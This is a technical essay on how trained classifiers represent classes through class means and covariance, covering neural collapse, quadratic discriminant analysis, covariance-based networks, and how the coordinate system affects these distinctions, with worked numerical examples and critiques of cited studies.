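| Class | 90% of the time | 10% of the time | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | −1 | +9 | 0 | 9 |

The means are equal, yet predicting A for positive values and B for negative ones is 90% accurate.

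Suppose the log-odds of class A are a weight times the value. A weight of 0 gives both classes a probability of 50% and a cross-entropy of 0.693. A weight of 0.1 raises the cross-entropy to 0.704, and a weight of 1 raises it to 1.18. With any positive weight, the log-odds are nine times as large in the 10% of cases the readout gets wrong as in the 90% it gets right, and the added loss on the errors always exceeds the reduction on the correct cases. A probe trained with cross-entropy would therefore settle on a weight of 0 and miss the threshold that classifies 90% of cases correctly.

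The classes differ in their skewness. Their variances are equal, as are their means, so the covariance doesn't contain class information either. Limiting the values to the range from −1 to 1 would change the means to 0.8 and −0.8, so a linear readout would work after this one nonlinear step.

*LEACE* describes its method as preventing all linear classifiers from detecting a concept, and one of its equivalent conditions is that every linear classifier treats the classes alike on average. As the example shows, equal class means guarantee this only for a classifier's average scores. Applying a threshold to those scores can still produce decisions that differ on average between the classes.

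### Neural collapse

The theorem shows that class means must differ in a working classifier, but they could be arranged in any way. Papyan and colleagues found that long training tends to produce one particular arrangement. Neural collapse, as they define it, has four parts:

- Within each class, latent vectors in the penultimate layer converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
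- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The class means form a simplex, the generalization of an equilateral triangle to any number of points. Two class means point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and four sit at the corners of a tetrahedron. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1). This is because the means are centred, so they add up to zero. If each has length 1, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1) × cosine, which is zero only when the cosine is −1/(C − 1). The angle is about 96 degrees with ten classes and almost exactly 90 with 1,000.

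The third and fourth parts follow from the first two under suitable assumptions. Webb and Lowe showed earlier that, for fixed latent vectors and squared-error loss, the best final layer is a version of linear discriminant analysis that uses the total covariance. Papyan and colleagues prove that once the within-class covariance is zero and the means form a simplex, this layer's weights are proportional to the class means. A dimension like dimension 2 in the earlier example is then no longer useful, because there is no within-class noise to correct for.

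One measure of how much within-class variation has shrunk is the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in each direction that separates the class means, summed over those directions and divided by the number of classes, C. In matrix form, this is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_W is the average within-class covariance, Σ_B is the between-class covariance, and † marks a pseudoinverse, an inverse that ignores directions where the class means don't differ.

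For the original four cats and dogs, the measure depends only on variance along the line joining the two class means. The within-class variance along it is 1 and the between-class variance is 8, so the measure is 1/8 divided by 2, or 0.0625. The dogs vary at right angles to that line, so spreading them out a hundred times further in that direction would not change the measure.

This explains how a network can show neural collapse by this measure while plenty of within-class covariance remains, as Xu and Liu found in their ResNet50. There is a good reason to ignore the other directions, however, because plain within-class variance penalizes a network for variation that doesn't affect its classifier's output, as *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out. In that paper's experiments, normalized within-class variance correlated with test accuracy.

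### How far trained networks collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models across three network architectures and seven image datasets, and presented the runs with the best final test error. Training lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, well past the point where the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. The within-class measure kept falling after that point. Test accuracy usually rose slightly, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points, but on ImageNet it fell for two of the three architectures.

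The amount of collapse varied widely by dataset. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) gives final values of about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. The ImageNet networks were trained on only 600 images per class without data augmentation (random changes to the images), so ordinary ImageNet training would probably leave even more variation.

How much the classes overlap at a value of 1 depends on the number of classes, C. If the class means form a simplex and the within-class spread is the same in every direction, any two means are √(2(C − 1)) standard deviations apart at that value, which is 4.2 for ten classes and 45 for 1,000. The ImageNet networks could therefore be far from collapse and still separate their classes well, unless the within-class variation lies along the directions that matter most for telling the classes apart.

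There are other limits:

**New images.** Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that collapse occurred on the training images but not on test images. They argue that full collapse on new images is unrealistic, because if it happened at every training-set size, a network trained on ten images would sort every new image into its most probable class. In their experiments, larger training sets brought more collapse on test images but less on training images. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives a bound on the gap between within-class variance on training data and in the whole population. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples per class. The two results are compatible because, for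 a training set of fixed size, the bound still allows some variance on new images.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured within-class variation in a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and in BERT, a language model, on two text datasets. It found no strong evidence of neural collapse on any of them within the standard number of training steps. Even long training doesn't always produce collapse. Hui and colleagues found that VGG networks, an older image architecture, kept noticeable within-class variation on the training images of CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The training algorithm may also matter, as *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) argues, and Papyan and colleagues used only stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

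Papyan's *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) found that class means separate from the within-class variation gradually across layers, and become closer to perpendicular as they do. Hui and colleagues report preliminary evidence that some collapse also occurs before the last layer. Results for these layers also depend on the measure used. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) found that, in networks with six hidden layers, a topological measure of within-class variability rose while the usual ratio fell.

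A simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions, so a language model that chooses between many more possible next words than it has latent dimensions can't arrange its class means as a simplex.

### What the remaining variation contains

Within-class variation can be informative even when it is tiny. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The latent vectors collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

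To measure how much of the original labelling survived, they split each of the five clusters in two with an unsupervised method that did not use the original labels. They then trained a linear probe to predict the resulting ten groups. On test images, the probe recovered the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. However, the method was set to find two groups in each cluster, and the accuracy is for the best matching of groups to class names.

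The classes hidden inside a merged class still differ in their means. If airplanes and dogs have slightly different means, their merged class has extra variance along the line between those means. The merged class's total covariance is the sum of the covariance within the original classes and the covariance between their means. So whether this information counts as covariance or as a difference in means depends on which labels you use.

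Yang and colleagues found the effect in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and it was weaker when the merged classes were similar. In a network trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the classes were grouped at random instead, the hidden classes were much easier to separate. The network seems to keep the differences between images that look different, whether or not the labels distinguish them.

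Hui and colleagues found that more collapse on the training set sometimes made the last layer's latent vectors worse for other tasks, as you'd expect if collapse removes distinctions that the training labels didn't need but other tasks can use.

### Does a classifier need correlated dimensions?

Bolatov and colleagues designed a classifier that relies on class means. They replaced the usual final layer with a Gaussian model in which the class means are fixed at the corners of a simplex and all classes share one covariance matrix. The rest of the network learns to place each image near the corner for its class.

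The experiments compared three versions of the shared covariance. A spherical covariance has the same variance in every direction. A diagonal covariance allows a different variance for each dimension, and a full covariance also allows correlations between dimensions. Each test accuracy is an average over three training runs.

| Shared covariance | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
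| Spherical | 93.38% | 90.49% | 65.20% |
| Diagonal | 93.32% | 90.31% | 65.02% |
| Full | 93.31% | 89.91% | 59.64% |

Allowing correlations between latent dimensions didn't help on any dataset, and on CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The earlier layers can learn to produce latent vectors that fit a spherical covariance, so the final step doesn't need to model correlations. In the 99 dimensions used for CIFAR-100, a full covariance also has 4,950 parameters to learn, while a spherical covariance has one. Bolatov and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters make training harder.

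The spherical version performed about as well as an ordinary classifier. With a pretrained ResNet-50, it reached 80.45% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.85% for a standard final layer. So means alone are enough for competitive accuracy when you train a network to use them. But the experiment doesn't test whether giving each class its own covariance would help, because every version used the same covariance for all classes.

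Fixing the class means also mattered. When Bolatov and colleagues let the network learn the means and covariance freely on synthetic data with three classes, the latent vectors formed very tight clusters, but two of the classes ended up in the same place, so the small variation within each class didn't help separate them. Accuracy was 67%, about what you'd get by recognizing one class and guessing between the other two.

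### Large models classify by means without collapsing

Large pretrained models are a better test of how ordinary networks encode classes, since nobody fixed their class means in advance. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, examined 36 vision, audio and language models. They scaled each class mean to length 1, took its dot product with each latent vector, and predicted the class with the highest dot product. This classifier uses only the class means, and its accuracy was close to that of trained linear readouts.

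On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it was 85.5% accurate with latent vectors from DINOv3 7B, a vision model trained without labels. The model was nowhere near neural collapse, since an image's latent vector was typically further from its class mean than the class mean was from zero.

To find out what causes the remaining errors, Avidan and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the residuals of each class, where a residual is an image's latent vector minus its class mean. This changed the directions of the within-class variation but not its amount or the class means. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%.

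The rotation works because the latent space has 4,096 dimensions. After a random rotation, the variation spreads across all of them, and its standard deviation along any one class mean is only about 2% of that mean's length. Before the rotation, much more of the variation lay along the means of the true class and a few similar classes. For example, a leopard's latent vector varied in the directions of the snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah means. The earlier calculation for ImageNet left open this exception, in which the variation lies along the directions that matter most.

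Only a few rival classes matter for each class. Restricting the choice to the true class and its top 6 rivals gave an accuracy within 3 percentage points of that on the full 1,000-way task, and using 37 rivals brought it within 1 point. In 90% of a class's images, the strongest competitor came from a set of 14.4 rivals on average.

In the Qwen3 family of language models, accuracy at predicting words in simple stories rose from 41% for the smallest model to 57% for the largest, even though within-class variation grew slightly relative to the class means. The direction of the variation improved, with more of it lying along the true class's mean and less along the strongest rival's.

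So classification relies on the class means, and the within-class covariance determines many of the mistakes. But variances alone don't correctly predict the number of mistakes. A theory that treated the variation as Gaussian overestimated accuracy for every model, because extreme values were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. After Avidan and colleagues corrected for this with one fitted number per model, the predicted accuracies of individual classes correlated at 0.95 with the measured ones in DINOv3 7B.

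Avidan and colleagues also found class information outside the means. They magnified the residuals until the class means were negligible in comparison, and so effectively equal. The same classifier was still 39% accurate, compared with 0.1% for guessing. As in the example with values of 1 and 9, a linear rule was far more accurate than chance without a useful difference in means. In 93% of classes, the latent vectors varied more along their own class's mean than along any other's, so a large positive value in that direction was a good clue to the class. A large negative value counted against the correct class, so a symmetric cloud of points could never exceed 50% accuracy on this test. Accuracy fell to chance when they rotated the residuals before magnifying them.

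## Class information in covariance when the means are equal

Two equally common Gaussian classes, A and B, can differ only in their covariance. For example, suppose two latent dimensions each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 in class A and −0.8 in class B. This is a smooth version of the earlier four-point example with opposite correlations.

### Reading the class from a product

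Each dimension has the same bell curve in both classes, so its AUC is 0.5, its mutual information with the class is zero, and any rule that uses it alone is right half the time.

The two dimensions together are much more informative. If their correlation is r, the log density at the point (x₁, x₂) is:

log density = constant − (x₁² − 2r x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (2(1 − r²))

Changing r from 0.8 to −0.8 only flips the sign of the middle term. When you subtract B's log density from A's, the constants and the squares cancel, which leaves:

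log-odds of A over B = 2r / (1 − r²) × x₁x₂ = 4.44 × x₁x₂

| Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 6.67 | 99.9% |
| −1.5 | −1 | 6.67 | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | −1 | −6.67 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 66% |

The best rule is to predict A when the product is positive and B when it is negative. In class A, the product is positive with probability ½ + arcsin(0.8)/π, so the rule is 79.5% accurate. Its mistakes are mostly points near an axis, where the product is close to zero.

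A linear readout can't beat the best constant prediction on cross-entropy here because the means are equal, but it can still exceed 50% accuracy. The sum of the two dimensions has a variance of 3.6 in class A and 0.4 in class B, so predicting A whenever the sum is above 1 is 62% accurate. That rule misclassifies class A points whose sum is far below zero, and no single straight line can separate the class A points at both extremes from class B.

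### The general quadratic rule

For any two Gaussian classes, the log-odds come from the log density used for linear discriminant analysis, but with a separate covariance matrix for each class. If the classes are equally common, subtracting gives:

log-odds of A over B = ½ [(x − μ_B)ᵀ Σ_B⁻¹ (x − μ_B) − (x − μ_A)ᵀ Σ_A⁻¹ (x − μ_A) − log(|Σ_A| / |Σ_B|)]

Here μ is a class mean and |Σ| is the determinant of a class covariance matrix, which measures the volume that class's points fill. The rule compares the point's squared Mahalanobis distances to the two means, then corrects for volume, because a class spread over a larger volume has lower density at any given Mahalanobis distance.

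When the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, which leaves ½ xᵀ(Σ_B⁻¹ − Σ_A⁻¹)x in the rule. This is quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), and the boundary between the classes is a quadratic surface. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) also derives such a boundary for two Gaussian categories. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the boundary consists of the two axes. *Cellwise Robust Discriminant Analysis* (2026) notes that QDA is impractical when some classes have too few examples to estimate their covariance.

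*Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) points out that if the classes are Gaussian, training a network with cross-entropy drives its predicted probabilities towards those of QDA as the amount of data grows. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the QDA rule and that training finds it.

QDA is guaranteed to be the best rule only when the classes are Gaussian. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) constructs two classes with identical means and identical covariances. Along one dimension, class 1 has three quarters of its points around −0.5 and the rest around 1.5, and class 2 is its mirror image. The four clusters barely overlap, so a more flexible rule could classify almost every point correctly, but QDA would give both classes the same probability everywhere.

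### Average evidence per example

The average log-odds in favour of A, over examples that really belong to A, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of A from B. It measures how much evidence a typical example provides, in nats (units of natural logarithm). For two zero-mean Gaussian classes with d dimensions, it is:

divergence of A from B = ½ [trace(Σ_B⁻¹ Σ_A) − d − log(|Σ_A| / |Σ_B|)]

In the example, the trace is 9.11, d is 2 and the determinants are equal, so the divergence is ½ × (9.11 − 2) = 3.56 nats. Averaging the log-odds over class A gives the same value, because the log-odds are 4.44 times the product and the product averages 0.8 in that class.

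Log-odds of 3.56 correspond to a probability of 97%, but the rule is 79.5% accurate. A minority of points with large products provide most of the evidence, and many others provide almost none. The divergence also differs from the amount of information about the label, which can't exceed one bit (0.69 nats) for two equally common classes.

The divergence is useful because it adds up across independent dimensions. Suppose 100 independent pairs of dimensions each have a correlation of 0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B. Multiplying the two values in one pair and using the sign of the product to predict the class is 53% accurate. Using the sign of the sum of all 100 products is about 84% accurate, the same as the earlier sum of 100 small mean differences.

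According to *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019), the covariance matrices of two zero-mean Gaussian classes with d dimensions need to differ by an amount of order 1/√d in their most different directions for a classifier to tell the classes apart. If the difference is much larger, the task becomes easy, and if it is much smaller, no classifier can do meaningfully better than chance. So a covariance difference too small to notice in any pair of dimensions can still separate two classes almost perfectly. In the paper's experiments with 450 dimensions, however, even very wide two-layer networks didn't reach the lowest possible error.

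### Different spreads or different directions

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the data's coordinates are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. In the two-dimensional example, both classes have eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, but class A is stretched along one diagonal and class B along the other.

*Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (Cohen, Oz and Levi, 2024) examines which factor matters more. It uses zero-mean Gaussian classes whose covariance eigenvalues follow a power law, as those of natural images roughly do. The i-th largest eigenvalue is i^(−1−α), so with α = 0.5 the three largest variances are 1, 0.35 and 0.19. A larger α makes the variances fall faster.

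In one version of the problem, the classes share their eigenvectors but have different exponents, α and α + Δα. Putting these into the divergence gives:

divergence of A from B = ½ [Σ i^Δα − d − Δα log(d!)]

where the sum runs from i = 1 to d. Swapping the classes gives a different value, because the divergence isn't symmetric.

In the other version, the classes share their eigenvalues but have unrelated, randomly rotated eigenvectors. The determinants are then equal, and the average divergence over random rotations is:

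average divergence = ½ [(Σ i^(1+α)) (Σ i^(−1−α)) / d − d]

For large d, this grows in proportion to d^(1+α). Rotation has such a large effect because class B has almost no variance in some directions. A random rotation gives class A ordinary variance in those directions, so its examples fall far outside the range of B's examples.

The paper's general formula for the average log-odds leaves out the factor of ½, so it would give 7.11 nats in the two-dimensional example instead of 3.56. The formulas for the two versions above include the factor and agree with the divergence. The paper's approximation of the rotated case for large d also has the wrong sign, which would give an impossible negative divergence. Neither error changes the paper's comparison, because the exact formula for the rotated case is correct.

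Cohen and colleagues then trained networks on both versions with 100 dimensions. Each network had a hidden layer of 100 units that squared their inputs, so it could represent the quadratic rule exactly, which a network with only linear layers can't do at any depth.

| Difference between the classes | Divergence of A from B | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents of 0.2 and 0.3, same eigenvectors | 4.0 nats | 91.1% |
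| Exponent of 0.2 in both, random eigenvectors | About 158 nats | 99.9% |

The divergences come from putting these settings into the formulas. If the log-odds are approximated as Gaussian, the best possible accuracy with different exponents is about 91%, so the network had little left to learn. Its score is lower because the problem is harder, not because it failed to use eigenvalues.

The comparison doesn't show that eigenvectors are inherently more informative. A random rotation in 100 dimensions makes the two sets of eigenvectors almost completely unrelated, while raising the exponent from 0.2 to 0.3 is a modest change. A slight rotation could easily provide less evidence than a large change in exponent. Cohen and colleagues limit the claim to cases where Δα is small compared with α.

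### Swapping eigenvectors in real images

Cohen and colleagues computed the covariance of the pixels in each class of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then generated zero-mean Gaussian samples with those covariances and trained a fully connected network and a ResNet-18 to tell one class's samples from another's.

They then tested the trained networks on samples from covariance matrices that combined the eigenvectors of one class with the eigenvalues of another. The networks assigned these samples to the class that supplied the eigenvectors. Changing the prediction took on the order of 100 eigenvector replacements, made a few at a time.

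They repeated the test with networks trained on real images, this time modifying test images instead of generating samples. They whitened the images, making the pixels uncorrelated with unit variance, and then gave them the chosen eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The eigenvectors again determined the prediction. When they gave CIFAR-10 airplane images the eigenvectors of another class, the network assigned the images to that class. Adding the class means back made no qualitative difference.

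This is good evidence that these networks respond to the directions in which pixels vary together, but weaker evidence that they ignore eigenvalues. The paper's plots show that the eigenvalues hardly differ between classes in either dataset, so swapping them barely changes the images. Even a network that was highly sensitive to eigenvalues might produce the same result.

Another problem with the gradual replacement is that eigenvectors taken from two classes aren't perpendicular to each other, so the hybrid matrix doesn't have exactly the intended eigenvectors. Cohen and colleagues report an error of 0.018 on a measure of how far the mixed eigenvectors are from perpendicular, but this low value doesn't establish that they are nearly perpendicular. Combining half of one random set of eigenvectors with half of an unrelated set would score about 0.022 in 1,024 dimensions, the size of the greyscale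 CIFAR-10 images in one of their experiments. This problem makes the count of about 100 hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the tests that replaced the whole set.

The paper acknowledges that giving real images a new covariance also changes their higher-order statistics in uncontrolled ways. Those higher-order changes could account for some of the change in predictions.

All these covariances describe the inputs (pixels or synthetic data), not the latent vectors that the networks learned. The experiments show what networks can extract from their inputs, but not how later layers encode class membership.

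### Four classes with identical channels

The permuted covariance task in *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* comes close to isolating covariance, which can't be done completely with real images. The task's four classes differ only in how the 200 input channels are grouped into blocks of ten.

To construct the task, the researchers start with one correlation matrix and shuffle the order of the channels differently for each class. For example, channels 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.9 in one class and 0.3 in another. The researchers then draw Gaussian samples with these correlations. Finally, they replace each value with its percentile, which lowers the correlations slightly, to about 0.89 and 0.29, but preserves the blocks.

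Shuffling the channels doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the classes differ only in their eigenvectors. If the shuffles are random, the divergence between two classes is about 500 nats before the conversion to percentiles, which is enough for QDA to reach 100% accuracy.

Linear discriminant analysis got about 35% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The excess probably comes from errors in estimating the means, not from real differences between them. These errors are largest in the directions where a class varies most, so each class's score varies most on that class's own examples. On those examples, it is therefore the highest of the four scores more than a quarter of the time. A rough calculation for this task puts the resulting accuracy at about a third. With two classes, this effect wouldn't help, because each score would still be the higher one half the time.

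The study focuses mainly on Dendrinet, a network of four model neurons, one for each class, whose inputs arrive on branching dendrites. Each branch combines excitatory and inhibitory inputs, with inhibition dividing the signal instead of subtracting from it. The branch then amplifies signals above a threshold. During training, a rewiring rule replaces very weak connections with new ones in random places.

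The researchers compared Dendrinet with ordinary networks that had one or two hidden layers and at least as many weights. They trained each version 40 times on different data, with 10,000 samples per run and a tenth held out for testing. Dendrinet was more accurate than the ordinary networks of matching size and approached QDA's accuracy as it grew. A flattened version with the same number of branches but fewer levels performed about as well as the ordinary networks with dense connections. Removing the divisive inhibition, the amplification or the rewiring lowered accuracy towards chance.

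The learned connections suggest how Dendrinet uses the correlations. If a branch adds up ten channels from one block, each with a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.9 = 91. In a class with a different random arrangement of blocks, the same sum has an average variance of only about 39. So a branch whose connections concentrate on one block can detect the class from how strongly its input fluctuates. Training produced such clusters of connections. Shuffling the excitatory connections afterwards reduced accuracy to about the level of linear discriminant analysis, and shuffling the inhibitory ones reduced it to chance. The shuffles disrupted more than the clusters, though, so they don't prove that clustering is necessary.

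### Fluctuations as the signal

Gilson, Dahmen and colleagues (2020), in *The covariance perceptron*, go further and make covariance both the input and the output of a network. A classical perceptron adds up its inputs with learned weights and applies a threshold. When the inputs are signals that change over time, the covariance perceptron classifies the fluctuations around their averages, whereas the usual approach classifies the averages and treats the fluctuations as noise.

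The simplest version is a linear network with weight matrix B. If the input signals have covariance P, the output signals have covariance:

Q = B P Bᵀ

Training adjusts B so that one class of signals produces a larger variance in output 1 and the other in output 2. With the two-dimensional example as input, output 1 could be the sum of the dimensions and output 2 their difference. Class A would give variances of 3.6 and 0.4, and class B would give 0.4 and 3.6.

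Gilson and colleagues tested a network with ten inputs and two outputs on ten covariance patterns, five in each class. After training, it classified noisy versions of the patterns with about 90% accuracy. It reached a similar average accuracy on simulated signals observed for at least 20 time points. With 100 inputs and 100 patterns, accuracy was around 75% for the same length of observation and rose with longer observation.

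In *Capacity of the covariance perceptron*, Dahmen, Gilson and Helias (2020) calculated how many patterns such a network could learn in principle, using random patterns with random labels in the limit of a very large number of inputs, m. A classical perceptron can learn up to 2m patterns, while a covariance perceptron that classifies by the covariance between two outputs can learn up to 8m. That is four times as many patterns with two sets of weights instead of one, or twice as many patterns per weight.

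The capacity falls as the number of outputs, n, grows. Each set of weights affects the covariance of its output with every other output, so the requirements start to conflict. The theoretical capacity is 8m/(n − 1), which equals that of the classical perceptron with five outputs and is lower with more than five.

Dahmen and colleagues also measured capacity in bits, and covariance has a larger advantage by this measure. A pattern of covariances between m inputs has m(m − 1)/2 separate entries, while a pattern of means has only m. When there are far fewer outputs (n) than inputs, the covariance perceptron stores about 2(m − 1)/(n − 1) times as much information per weight as a perceptron that uses means.

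These are theoretical limits, and finding weights that reach them is hard. In tests with 100 inputs, the best optimization method failed at about three patterns per weight, below the predicted limit of four. Dahmen and colleagues suspect that the optimizer missed the best solution, but they think the theory's assumption of a single solution might also break down. The calculation also assumes that the network has the exact covariances, but real observations provide only estimates.

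A more basic difference from ordinary classifiers is that the covariance perceptron receives many samples of the same signal before it decides. In the two-dimensional example, 20 independent samples from the same class would provide 71 nats of evidence on average, compared with 3.56 from one sample. An image classifier normally gets one latent vector per image. A single vector has no covariance, so the classifier can only check whether the vector fits one class's covariance better than another's. The capacity results don't directly apply to image classifiers.

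### From constructed cases to ordinary classifiers

The two-dimensional example proves that covariance can contain class information when the means and marginals contain none. The trained networks show that learning can find this information even when it involves hundreds of dimensions. The image experiments show that covariance matters for real pixel data as well as synthetic data.

These studies don't show that an ordinary classifier stores the class in the covariance of its late-layer activations. In most of them, researchers chose the input distribution so that covariance was the only useful clue to the class, or the main one. The networks had to use that clue to succeed, but they didn't have to preserve it in the same form.

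The final layer of an ordinary classifier is linear and needs the class means to differ, so a network that classifies equal-mean inputs well must have converted the class information into a difference in means before that layer.

Cohen and colleagues observed a network turning a pure covariance difference between classes into a difference in means. They trained a ResNet-18 on Gaussian versions of two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5,000 samples per class and both input means set to zero. It reached 99.9% test accuracy, and its penultimate layer showed neural collapse, with the latent vectors gathering around separate class means. The result was essentially the same when the inputs kept their original means.

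Dendrinet worked similarly, although it was modelled on biological neurons. Its branches first turned differences in correlation into differences in the variance of their signals. The amplification then turned those into differences in average output, which determined the predicted class.

Late layers may still have covariance differences between classes, because the penultimate layer can contain variation that the final layer ignores. Good accuracy on a covariance task is not evidence of these differences, so finding them requires measuring the latent vectors of each class separately.

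## Whether the distinction survives a change of coordinates

In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, neither dimension alone distinguishes class A from class B. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes that. The new dimensions are the sum and the difference of the old ones, each divided by √2 to keep the scale the same.

| | Variance, dimension 1 | Variance, dimension 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
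| Class A, original axes | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Class B, original axes | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Class A, rotated axes | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Class B, rotated axes | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 |

After the change of coordinates, the apparent correlation code is a difference in the spread of single dimensions. Predicting A whenever the first new dimension is more than 0.70 from zero is correct 74% of the time, compared with 50% using either original dimension alone.

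The problem is no easier than before, though. The product x₁x₂ is half the difference between the squares of the new dimensions, so the best overall rule, still 79.5% accurate, is now to predict A when the first new dimension is further from zero than the second. The class means are also still equal, as they would be after any linear change of coordinates.

### Removing the correlations from two classes

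For any two classes with invertible covariance matrices, you can find a single linear change of coordinates that removes the correlations within each class.

First multiply every latent vector by Σ_A^(−1/2), the inverse square root of class A's covariance matrix. This whitens class A, giving it a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Class B's covariance becomes:

M = Σ_A^(−1/2) Σ_B Σ_A^(−1/2)

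Rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of M then makes class B's covariance diagonal. Class A's covariance has the same variance in every direction, so the rotation doesn't change it.

The diagonal entries, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the ratios of class B's variance to class A's along the new dimensions. In the example they are 1/9 and 9. If the classes are Gaussian, equally common and have means of zero, the log-odds in the new coordinates z are:

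log-odds of A over B = ½ Σ [(1/λᵢ − 1) zᵢ² + log λᵢ]

Each dimension contributes its own term, with no products of dimensions. So with two classes, whether a covariance difference is in the correlations or in the spreads of single dimensions depends on the coordinates. So does the distinction Cohen and colleagues drew between differences in eigenvalues and differences in eigenvectors, which they measured in pixel coordinates.

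A rotation was enough in the example because the two covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors. In general, the whitening step also stretches the space, so the new axes aren't perpendicular in the original coordinates.

### Why it usually fails for three classes

Gomes (2026), in *Simultaneous diagonalization via congruence*, gives the exact condition under which one change of coordinates can diagonalize more than two matrices. For covariances, the remaining classes' matrices must commute after you whiten by one class, meaning that multiplying any two of them gives the same result in either order. It doesn't matter which class you whiten by.

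Here is a case where they don't commute:

| Class | Variance, dimension 1 | Variance, dimension 2 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 |

No linear change of coordinates removes the correlations within all three classes. Class A is already white, so a single change could do this only if the covariance matrices of B and C commuted. They don't, because multiplying B's matrix by C's gives 0.8 in the top right corner, while the reverse order gives 3.2. Rotating by 45 degrees, for example, removes B's correlation but gives C a correlation of 0.6. The rotation would work if C had equal variances.

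With three or more classes, usually no linear change of coordinates can remove the correlations within every class. A linear change of coordinates in d dimensions has d² free parameters, but d of them only rescale the axes, which can't remove a correlation, so d(d − 1) remain. Each class has d(d − 1)/2 correlations to remove, so there are just enough parameters for two classes and too few for three, unless the covariances share some structure.

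A class's latent covariance matrix Σ often can't be inverted, for example when the class has fewer examples than there are dimensions. *Simultaneous diagonalization via congruence of Hermitian matrices* (2020) covers this case. It shows that one change of coordinates can diagonalize the covariances of all the classes exactly when there is a single positive definite matrix Q for which their matrices QΣQ commute.

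With three or more classes, there may be no choice of axes that removes the correlations from every class at once. In that case, the correlations reflect the classes themselves and not just the chosen axes.

### Facts that depend on the coordinates

| Fact | Unchanged by rotation? | Unchanged by any invertible linear change? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the class means differ | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the class covariances differ | Yes | Yes |
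| Best accuracy of an unrestricted linear or quadratic readout | Yes | Yes |
| Angles between class means | Yes | No |
| Eigenvalues of a class covariance | Yes | No |
| Selectivity or mutual information of a single dimension | No | No |
| Off-diagonal entries of a covariance matrix | No | No |
| Number of dimensions on which the class means differ | No | No |

A change of coordinates with matrix T multiplies the difference between two class means by T, so the new difference is zero only if the old one was. Each covariance Σ becomes TΣTᵀ, so two covariances are equal afterwards only if they were equal before. A readout can adjust its weights to undo the change, so its best accuracy stays the same unless you penalize large weights or limit the number of dimensions it can use. Those restrictions depend on the axes.

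Unlike linear changes, nonlinear changes of coordinates can make equal class means unequal, even when they are invertible. In the earlier example of equal means with opposite skewness, taking cube roots changes the class means from 0 to 0.69 and −0.69.

Sparsity can depend on the coordinates, though it is especially easy to mistake for a property of the classes. In *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, Chen and Tang (2021) simulated two classes with 800 dimensions whose means differed on only ten of them. When every pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.5, the best linear rule gave each of those ten dimensions a weight of 1.98 and each of the other 790 a weight of −0.02. After whitening, the class means differed on all 800 dimensions. So the number of dimensions that carry the class could be 10 or 800, depending on the coordinates and on whether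 you count mean differences or weights.

### Are the network's own axes special?

You could avoid the ambiguity by always using the network's own units as the axes. The layers on either side determine whether this choice is more than a convention.

A linear layer can undo a rotation of its input. If you replace the latent vector x with Rx, where R is a rotation, you can keep the next layer's output the same by replacing its weights W with WRᵀ. If the layer that produces x is also linear, its weights can include the rotation. The original and rotated networks then compute the same function with different latent axes, so the function doesn't determine which set of axes is the right one.

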